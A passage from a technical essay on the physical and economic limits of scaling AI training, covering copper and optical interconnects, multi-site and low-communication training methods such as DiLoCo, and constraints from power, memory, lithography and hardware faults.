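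Gherghescu and colleagues reach a similarly favourable result using a different method. They planned a $100 billion data centre with 1.67 million Blackwell accelerators and worked out how a model of 96 trillion weights would run on it. In each forward and backward pass, the accelerators spend about 400 milliseconds per layer calculating and about 21 milliseconds waiting for data exchanges that can't overlap with the calculation. Waiting takes up 5% of the time for this dense model and 20% for a sparse one of similar size. If the links inside the rack were as slow as those between racks, the shares would be over 40% and 75%.

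The study makes two optimistic assumptions. First, it assumes a perfect network. When Gherghescu and colleagues simulated a standard network protocol, messages that should have taken 1 millisecond took 9, because many of them collided on the same links. Spreading each message over all available paths nearly removed the problem, but this needs new hardware. Second, the study assumes a very large batch. The plan has 696 copies of the model, each with 134 pipeline stages that process 32,000 tokens at a time. Filling all the stages takes about 3 billion tokens per batch, thirty times the largest batches in Nvidia's experiments with Muon and SOAP.

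### Why copper stops at the rack

The fast links inside today's racks are copper, which limits how far a domain can extend. A sharp electrical pulse spreads out as it travels along a wire, and if the next pulse follows too soon, the two blur together. As with delay on a chip, the time a pulse needs to rise at the far end grows with the square of the wire's length, and a thicker wire shortens it. Miller and Ozaktas (1997), in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects from the Aspect Ratio*, derived a simple limit from this:

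bits per second ≈ k × A / l²

where l is the length of the connection and A is the total cross-section of its wiring. The constant k is about 10¹⁵ for good cables and 10¹⁶ for small wires on a chip. It rises to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ if extra circuits compensate for the spreading, which engineers call equalization.

The limit depends on the total cross-sectional area of the wires, so replacing one thick cable with many thin ones doesn't raise it. Shrinking the whole machine doesn't raise it either, because halving every dimension reduces both the cross-sectional area and the square of the wire length to a quarter. To exceed the limit, designers have to add repeaters or use more elaborate signals, such as several voltage levels instead of two.

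A Blackwell accelerator exchanges 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, counting both directions. With k = 10¹⁷, carrying this over one metre of wiring would take a cross-section of about 1.4 cm². Ten metres would take 144 cm², and the bundle for all 72 accelerators in a rack would have a cross-section of about a square metre, larger than the floor area of a typical rack. Better equalization and signalling can reduce these areas, but each doubling of the data rate still shortens the reach of a given cable by about 30%.

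In practice, copper cables can carry the fastest signals only a metre or two, roughly the height of a rack. In large clusters, Nvidia moves the network switches from each rack to the end of the row. Copper is impractical over that distance at 800 gigabits per second, so nearly every link from a server to a switch has to be optical, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia outlines plans for using light for communication between AI GPUs*.

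Miller and Ozaktas point out that the limit mainly affects machines in which one processor must communicate directly with many others. A grid like Veedrac's largely avoids the limit because its links stay short no matter how many tiles the builder adds.

### What optical links cost

Light in a fibre doesn't have this problem, because the loss barely depends on how fast the sender switches the signal. Miller and Ozaktas give the example of a fibre 125 micrometres thick and 15 km long. It loses about half its light, and in 1997 it could routinely carry 100 million bits per second. A simple copper line of the same dimensions would carry less than a tenth of a bit per second.

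The drawback of optical links is the energy needed to convert signals between electricity and light. In most systems, the converter is a pluggable module at the front of the switch, connected to the switch chip by 15 to 30 cm of copper. According to Nvidia, a signal can lose 22 decibels in the copper, more than 99% of its power. The module therefore needs a processor to clean up the signal, and this processor uses 6 to 8 of the 14 to 17 watts that a typical 800-gigabit module draws.

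Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the same package as the chip, millimetres away. This cuts the signal loss to 4 decibels and makes the extra processor unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* quotes Nvidia figures showing that a 1.6-terabit link uses about 30 watts with pluggable modules and 9 watts with co-packaged optics. That is a drop from about 19 to 6 picojoules per bit.

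These savings matter most for high-speed domains. Replacing all of a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink connections with optical ones would take the equivalent of nine 1.6-terabit ports, counting both ends. Pluggable modules would draw about 270 watts, a large addition to an accelerator that uses a little over a kilowatt, while co-packaged ports would draw about 80 watts.

Links between chips could in principle use much less energy. Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, set a target of 0.01 picojoules per bit for links from 1 cm to 10 metres, less than 1/500 of Nvidia's figure for co-packaged optics. An optical link only has to power the devices at its ends, while an electrical link has to charge and discharge its whole wire. Miller stresses that better lasers and detectors would not be enough, because the circuits that combine,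 time and amplify the signals also use picojoules per bit. He proposes sending data over many parallel beams, each at a lower rate, which would make most of these circuits unnecessary. This approach is still at the research stage, and it would not reduce the energy needed to read from main memory.

### How far co-packaged optics has come

By late 2026, a small number of network switches used co-packaged optics, but the technology did not yet connect accelerators within a high-speed domain on a commercial scale. TrendForce reported in July that Nvidia had shipped its new optical switch to some partners and that its competitor Broadcom was also shipping in small volumes, according to 聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028 if manufacturers can make enough optical engines (the converters) and secure enough silicon-photonics and advanced packaging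 capacity.

Packaging many engines together makes yield a problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis considered a package with 32 engines, each with a 95% chance of being attached successfully. The chance that all 32 work is 0.95³², or 19%, and replacing a faulty engine puts the others at risk. Critics replied that the calculation ignores testing, spare engines and future improvements in yield. Reliability after assembly looks better. Broadcom says its systems ran for more than a million port-hours in tests at Meta without a link dropping out.

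Some manufacturers plan an intermediate step, near-packaged optics, which puts the optical engine in a socket beside the chip. This saves much of the power that co-packaged optics would save and lets technicians replace a failed engine.

Optical links between accelerators will take longer. Lumentum, which makes lasers for Nvidia, expects to ship products for high-speed domains in volume from the second half of 2027, with the first customers deploying them in 2028. The head of Lightmatter, which makes optical chips, does not expect co-packaged optics to reach very large volumes until between late 2028 and 2029. He also warns of shortages of lasers and fibre, because a high-speed domain may need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as the network between racks, according to 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter 揭 CPO 放量時程 日月光、創意參與矽光子布局*. In December 2026, Ayar Labs and the chip designer MediaTek had only just sent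 their designs for such links to be manufactured, and customers had not yet received the first chips, according to Business News This Week's *Ayar Labs and MediaTek Collaborate to Tape Out Portfolio of Optical Engines* (2026). These companies all sell optical products, so their dates are more likely to be too early than too late.

### Physics and price

Copper links have a short reach for physical reasons, and sharing a calculation among more chips creates extra traffic for geometric ones. Neither effect sets a maximum size for a cluster, because builders can switch to fibre and install more of it. How much they install depends mainly on cost.

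Gherghescu and colleagues estimated the cost of networking 800,000 accelerators at one site. A standard network would need 2.4 million links between switches, most of them tens of metres long. With optical modules at $1,000 each, the links alone would cost about $5 billion, which is the usual budget for the whole network of a $50 billion data centre. Dividing the network into parallel parts would halve the number of switch chips and cut the number of links by two-thirds.

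The threshold rises with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers, so doubling that bandwidth raises the threshold 16-fold, until latency or the links inside the servers become the tighter limit. If a network's price grows in proportion to its bandwidth, the doubling costs about another tenth of the data centre's budget. Few developers would let expensive accelerators sit idle to save that much. Memory bandwidth is harder to buy separately because it comes with the accelerator.

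The accelerators themselves would cost far more. Completing a run of 10³⁰ FLOP in 90 days would take about 710,000 Blackwell racks, even if they ran at full 16-bit speed the whole time. Gherghescu and colleagues give figures of $3 million and 130 kilowatts per rack, so the racks would cost about $2 trillion and draw more than 90 gigawatts.

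## Training one model across distant sites

A training run that draws 90 gigawatts would have to spread over many sites. Developers have already split much smaller runs across buildings, mostly because they couldn't get enough power in one place. Signal delay wouldn't prevent the sites from being thousands of kilometres apart if each held a complete copy of the model. But so far, developers have demonstrated multi-site training only over much shorter distances or with much smaller models.

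### One exchange per step

When sites share a run by data parallelism, the traffic between them depends on the size of the model, not the size of the batch. Each site adds up the gradients from its own tokens before it sends anything, so it sends one number per weight:

data per step ≈ number of weights × bits per number

A model with a trillion weights and 16 bits per gradient value produces 16 terabits of gradient data per step, whether the batch has 4 million tokens or 400 million. With a larger batch, each site does more arithmetic between exchanges of the same size.

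Sites can exchange some gradients while they are still computing others. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so a site can send those while it works on the earlier layers. The first layer's gradients come last, and no site can start the next step until it has the combined result.

Google used this method for its first Gemini models, according to company statements collected by the supercomputing writer Glenn Lockwood. It grouped its TPUs into "superpods" of 4,096, gave each superpod one copy of the model, and synchronized the copies at every step, both within and between data centres. The statements don't include the distances between sites. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, located three Google sites around Omaha about 15 miles (24 km) from one another and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away. A round trip through 80 km of fibre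 takes less than a millisecond. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, suspects that Google used two to four buildings close together for the later Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but Lockwood's notes don't give the distance between them. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. This is the longest distance stated for any such test.

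Microsoft has built a permanent link of about the same length. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre that will let sites in different states work on one training job. It quotes the company's Mark Russinovich as saying of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", and it doesn't name a model that Microsoft has trained across both sites.

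Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which announces a 1,100 km link, also calls the speed of light "now a key bottleneck", but the remark concerns connections within a site. Microsoft gave the Atlanta building two floors to shorten the cables between racks. Shortening a cable by 50 metres saves a quarter of a microsecond, which is little compared with the minimum of about 9 microseconds that each multiplication takes. A round trip between Atlanta and Wisconsin takes at least 11 milliseconds, more than 40,000 times as long as that saving. But a data-parallel run makes the trip only once per step, and 11 milliseconds is 1.5% of the 0.76 seconds that a step could take in a run of Grok 4's size.

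### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out how a much larger run could span the eastern United States. Its design places data centres near 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together they would have 10 gigawatts, enough for about 51,000 Blackwell racks, or 3.7 million accelerators. At 30% utilization, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days. The run would train a sparse model, which would have 72 trillion weights and use 4 trillion of them for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

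Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, based on an extrapolation of research on critical batch sizes. The run then has 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites pass partial sums around the ring in both directions, and each link carries about one full set of gradients each way per step. With links of 6 petabits per second,

exchange time = (72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) / (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) + 4,800 km / (200,000 km per second)

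= 0.19 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

The exchange would lengthen the 100-day run by less than five days even if none of it overlapped with arithmetic. Signal delay accounts for only about a ninth of the exchange time. The 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts is less than 1% of a 4.8-second step, although Patel and colleagues had written that it would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training.

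The bandwidth is 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. According to Lockwood, it is also 15 times the 400 terabits that Microsoft has claimed for its whole network between sites. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

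The estimate appears to omit the optical modules at the ends of each link. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so the ring would use about 345,000 modules. At $1,000 each, the price Gherghescu and colleagues assumed for modules inside a data centre, they would nearly double the cost of the network. Long-distance modules cost more, but even at $10,000 each, the whole network would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and racks.

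The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. Nvidia's experiments with the Muon and SOAP optimizers went up to 100 million tokens per batch. At that size, Epoch AI's run would need 20 million steps of 0.43 seconds. To stay within 5% of the step, an exchange could take at most 22 milliseconds, but a signal takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. No amount of bandwidth would meet that limit, though overlapping the exchange with arithmetic could hide some of the delay. The developer would have to use a shorter ring, accept more waiting or synchronize less often.

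Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and require permits in many places. It thinks they will turn to networks of sites for runs above about 10 gigawatts.

### Synchronizing every few dozen steps

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which lets the copies of a model differ for a while. It repeats four operations:

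1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps, called inner steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. Site m finishes with the weights θₘ.
3. The sites exchange their changes and average them.
4. An outer optimizer treats the average change as a gradient, uses it to update θ, and gives every site the new weights.

For M sites, the average in the third operation is

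Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of each outer update into the next.

Each site sends one number per weight every H steps instead of every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. In the original experiments, which used small language models, training across eight groups of accelerators matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

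However, copies that train alone for longer move further apart. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), their average change then becomes a poorer guide to the update that closely synchronized training would have made, and more inner steps give a worse model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the changes from different sites are almost at right angles to one another. If M such changes have equal length, their average is shorter by a factor of √M, so with 16 sites the outer update is only a quarter as long as each site's change. They corrected this by averaging the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 copies, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image benchmarks.

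The original method also sends the whole model at once and then nothing for H steps, so it still needs a fast link for short periods. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps while training continues. If each step in Epoch AI's design exchanged one of 24 fragments and the exchange could take the whole step, a link would need only about 10 terabits per second instead of 6,000. One pair of fibres could carry that, compared with about 120 pairs in the original plan. Nobody has shown that a model with 72 trillion weights would learn equally well this way.

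Other variants reduce communication further, but by much smaller factors. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges during training and communicates 27% less than DiLoCo in pretraining. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies remain slightly different after each exchange, so they spend less time waiting for one another.

### Google's tests of a looser design

DiLoCo and its streaming version still make fast sites wait for slow ones. The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes most of this waiting. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments in the background to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment after receiving it from just one learner. It usually waits briefly for more, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

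In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed two generations of TPUs and added random differences in speed. When the program waited for all eight learners before updating, the accelerators did useful work 84% of the time. When it updated as soon as one learner reported, that share rose to 100%, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back up to 37.0 and kept the share of useful time at 100%.

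The main experiments compared training with eight learners to ordinary data parallelism. Each learner exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. The table gives average benchmark scores from runs without hardware failures.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
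| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

The text scores are practically equal. DiLoCo's image scores are lower in the three shorter runs but not in the longer ones, so any loss seems to shrink with more training. After further training for use as an assistant, the last DiLoCo model in the table scored 18.6 on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and 35.4 on school mathematics, while the ordinary model scored 21.4 and 23.8. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the scores are noisy, which could hide a small loss. A 2025 study by Acker and colleagues found that their variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

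Google also ran the method over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the work, gives the bandwidth between the regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can get without new cables. At that speed and 16 bits per weight, a full set of gradients would take 38 to 96 seconds to send, while an average fragment takes 1.6 to 4 seconds. The distributed run was about as fast as one in a single data centre.

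According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. Douillard, Rush and colleagues themselves call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large conventional run would secure more bandwidth first, as in Epoch AI's design. The experiment is good evidence that infrequent synchronization works over cheap links, but it doesn't show that synchronizing at every step would fail if the developer paid for more bandwidth.

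Two other comparisons in the announcement need similar care. It says a conventional run across eight data centres needs 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo only 0.84. Both numbers come from a simulation with 5 billion weights, and the 0.84 includes compression to 4 bits per number. Without compression, DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second. The announcement also says the accelerators did useful work 88% of the time despite frequent failures, compared with 27% for conventional training. But the 27% is for a system that stops completely whenever a chip fails. In the same simulation of 1.2 million chips, a conventional system that can continue without the failed group reached 58%.

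### Training over the open internet

Some groups have trained models on computers that belong to different people and communicate over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) described the largest such run to date, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators could join or leave during the run.

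Each participant trained for 30 inner steps and then compressed its changes. It divided them into groups of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Every number that it sent took up 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for the position:

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

This is 146 times less than sending every change as a 32-bit number. An update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. But each participant has to download every other participant's update that counts in that round, so its traffic grows with the number of participants.

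Participants saved whatever they left out of one update and added most of it to the next, a technique called error feedback. This may explain why such severe compression worked. When Google compressed its exchanges to 4 bits per number, the model's error on validation data rose by only 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%.

An open run also has to deal with faulty or dishonest participants. A program tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they reduced the model's error, and chose which to include. It penalised participants whose updates reduced the error more on random data than on their assigned data, since they had probably copied someone else's work. There were fewer participants than expected, so Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule partway through.

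Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The two models used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that such training can produce a competent model by the standards of 2023.

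The table estimates the size of these runs at 6 FLOP per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo (longest 5-billion-weight run) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 17,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Psyche Consilience (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
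| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |

A factor of 1,000 corresponds to four to five years of growth at the recent pace of frontier training. Training Covenant-72B took only about 1.5 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did in 2020. A larger run also does not guarantee a better model. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while the much smaller INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

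Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will produce frontier models. The method is more useful as evidence that training can tolerate infrequent, incomplete updates. If a model can learn from updates that arrive every 30 steps with 98% of the numbers missing, a developer with private fibre has a lot of room to reduce traffic.

### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits distant sites better than pretraining because the sites don't need to exchange gradients. One site can update the weights and send them to the others, which send back answers.

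Suppose that the model has a trillion weights and that each update uses 10,000 answers of 100,000 tokens. With an update every 13 minutes, as in the earlier example of 10,000 updates in 90 days, the traffic for a site is

weights received = 10¹² × 16 bits / 780 seconds ≈ 20 gigabits per second

answers sent = 10⁹ tokens × 32 bits / 780 seconds ≈ 40 megabits per second

The second figure assumes that one site generates all the answers. Pretraining the same model with an exchange every 0.76 seconds would require about 21 terabits per second, a thousand times as much. At 20 gigabits per second, the new weights take the full 13 minutes to arrive, so the answers come from a model that is at least one update old. A link ten times as fast would cut the transfer to 80 seconds.

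Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-1, has trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning over the internet. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a 10-gigawatt network would go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, but it designed its network for pretraining because that is the harder case. It also warns that a new training method could require more communication and give single sites an advantage again.

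### Orbit and the moon

In 2025 Google researchers proposed a data centre made of satellites that carry TPUs and communicate by laser. The satellites would fly close together to get enough bandwidth, and the proposal's example has 81 of them within a radius of 1 km. Light crosses such a group in 7 microseconds, about as long as a signal takes to travel through 1.3 km of fibre, so the delay between satellites would be no worse than on a large campus. A signal from an orbit 600 km up reaches the ground directly below in 2 milliseconds, which is no worse than the delay between neighbouring regions.

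The hardware tests have been far smaller than the proposed systems. Google exposed a TPU to radiation on the ground, and it survived a dose equivalent to five years in orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100. Neither test split a training step across accelerators on separate satellites.

*The Moon Should Be a Computer* (Shams, 2025) proposes building computers on the moon. Omar Shams, an AI engineer at Google writing in a personal capacity, argues that if humanity's energy use grew a hundredfold, the waste heat alone would make the Earth uninhabitable. He rejects low orbit because collisions could fill it with debris. The moon has plenty of silicon, and he expects robots to be able to mine it and build chip factories there within a few decades.

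Shams estimates that covering half the moon with processors and solar panels could support a billion times the computation of the original 150-megawatt Colossus. At Colossus's efficiency, that much computation would take 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than ten times all the sunlight that falls on the moon. Covering half the surface with 20%-efficient panels would supply about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ watts on average, so the processors would have to be more than 100 times as efficient as those in Colossus. That is over half of the improvement that Ho and colleagues think is possible with CMOS. Shams's more ambitious figure, a trillion times Colossus, would need a technology other than CMOS.

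Delay within such a machine would be manageable. A signal in fibre would take about 27 milliseconds to travel along the surface to the opposite side of the moon, slightly longer than it takes to cross the United States. The machine could be organised like Epoch AI's network.

The link to Earth is much slower because light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back. If a run of Grok 4's size synchronized across that distance at each of its 10 million steps, the round trips alone would take almost 300 days. With Epoch AI's 4.8-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo could hide the delay, since it lets training continue for two steps during an exchange. For a model with 72 trillion weights, the link would still have to carry about 10 terabits per second to exchange the fragments. It would be much easier to train each model entirely on one side and send only the finished weights across.

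## Power, chip supply, faults and money

Developers link distant sites mainly because one site can't get enough electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that each one needs 1,700 watts in a data centre, including servers, networking and cooling. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts. The largest sites of 2026 have around 40 times as much power.

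In September, Colossus 2 was the largest operating site, with about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware. By November, a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI infers some of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could be wrong. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

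Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. Construction plans suggest that capacity will grow more slowly. The largest site Epoch AI expects by January 2028 would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That is about 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity, compared with more than four times if capacity kept doubling every seven months. However, some data centres take less than a year to build, so a project that nobody has started yet could still become the largest by then.

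### Why the grid is slow

A grid can supply a large new customer only if it has capacity to spare:

headroom = dependable capacity − peak demand − required reserve

Dependable capacity is the power a grid operator can count on when supply is tightest. Solar panels add little to it, because supply now tends to be tightest around sunset. Batteries help at first, but each additional one adds less once there are enough to cover the evening. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts each of solar panels and batteries a year, but only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity from all sources. They expect new data centres to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. On their figures, headroom turns negative by 2027.

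PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, is already short of capacity. Its auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of 14.4%, about 6.5 gigawatts below the 20% target.

New power plants can't close such gaps quickly. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a new gas plant takes at least four years. Many projects also fail after reaching the front of the queue. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of PJM projects that already had signed connection agreements, largely because they could not get permits, equipment or financing. Data centre owners also face delays. A utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

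### Generating power on site

A data centre can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in the first part of 2026. Google, long reluctant to burn gas on site, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one off-grid campus and 900 megawatts of fuel cells at another.

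On-site power used to be expensive mainly because a single plant needs many spare generators to match the reliability of a grid. AI developers are now willing to accept more interruptions. Meta aims to run many of its own AI data centres 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year, and gives them no backup generators. Backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so omitting them saves around $1 billion on a one-gigawatt site.

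In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Patel argues that the price of power barely matters. Owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, and he says that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to $1.50. The increase may be slightly larger, because at 1,700 watts and the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI gives for data centres, electricity costs 15 cents an hour. Even so, doubling that would raise the total hourly cost by only about a tenth.

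Patel also thinks the existing grid has a lot of spare capacity, because utilities size it for the hottest days of the year. He estimates that data centres could use another 20% of the grid's capacity, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries and rarely used plants covered the few hours of peak demand. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

### Whether power is the tightest limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Patel disagrees and says chips are again the tightest limit. Epoch AI ranked power as the top constraint in 2024, but in December 2025 it published an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

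The figures on grid headroom support CSIS, and power shortages have delayed some projects by years, but total capacity has still grown quickly. AI data centres worldwide reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. However, the optimistic forecasts come largely from one source, Patel, who also co-wrote *US Grid Constraints* and whose company sells forecasts to the industry.

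Labour is the weakest point in Patel's case. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, half the number of electricians in the United States. Patel agrees that labour is a "humongous constraint". He expects builders to ease it by assembling whole rows of servers, with their cooling and wiring, in Asian factories. Political opposition to new sites is also growing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

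None of this comes from a physical limit on electricity. According to Anthropic, which was arguing for faster permits, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, while the United States added several dozen. The United States has also built quickly before, adding a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

### Packaging and memory

Two years ago, the scarcest step in making accelerators was CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. TSMC relieved that shortage fairly quickly. It planned to raise capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 35,000 a month in December 2024, and Epoch AI found that recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100% a year. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, so a manufacturer can add capacity sooner.

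Memory will probably stay scarce for longer. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers from TSMC's "3 nm" process, 6,000 from its "5 nm" process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Almost three quarters of those wafers are for memory. DRAM density doubles only about once a decade, so manufacturers have to meet most of the demand with more wafers, and a new factory takes two to three years to build.

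The chief executive of SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, but Patel also expects a severe shortage. Until recently, manufacturers could divert capacity from phones and personal computers to AI. Patel says little is left to divert, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. DRAM with cells stacked inside one die would yield far more bits from each wafer, but manufacturers don't plan to make it until the end of the decade or later.

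### Lithography machines

Patel expects the machines that print the finest patterns to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A "3 nm" wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

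passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt per year = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers own 250 to 300 EUV machines, and ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to just over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI hardware a year if they used the machines for nothing else.

ASML can't raise output much faster, even if customers offer more money. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, and the 3.5 machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion, so buyers could easily afford a higher price. But each machine has around 18 extremely precise mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers with a small, specialised workforce. Patel says each machine depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, many of which don't believe the forecasts of AI demand and are expanding cautiously.

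Patel's ceiling may be too low. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt network of Blackwell racks had about 370,000 accelerators per gigawatt. Each accelerator has two large dies, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them, so a gigawatt would take around 12,000 wafers if there were no defects. Defects, other processors and network chips would have to account for the rest of Patel's 55,000. He also leaves out future gains in the machines' speed, though past gains have been substantial.

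Chipmakers could also return to "7 nm" factories, which can work without EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, noted that Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic speed rose only about threefold between the "7 nm" A100 and the B100. Dylan Patel replied that the real difference is larger, because newer chips also use other number formats and run current models much better. He thinks a return to older processes is unlikely, but possible if computing power becomes valuable enough.

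New AI capacity now comes to 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. A ceiling of 200 gigawatts in 2030 would let annual additions grow seven- to tenfold over four years, or about 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators also become about 1.28 times as efficient each year. Together, these rates let the computing power of new hardware grow slightly more than twofold a year. Training runs could keep growing four- to fivefold a year only if they used a rising share of all accelerators or lasted longer.

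### Faults

When one accelerator fails in an ordinary training run, all the others have to stop, because they can't complete the next exchange without it. Suppose that each accelerator fails at random, on average once every T hours. A run on n of them then has n/T failures an hour, so

average time between interruptions = T / n

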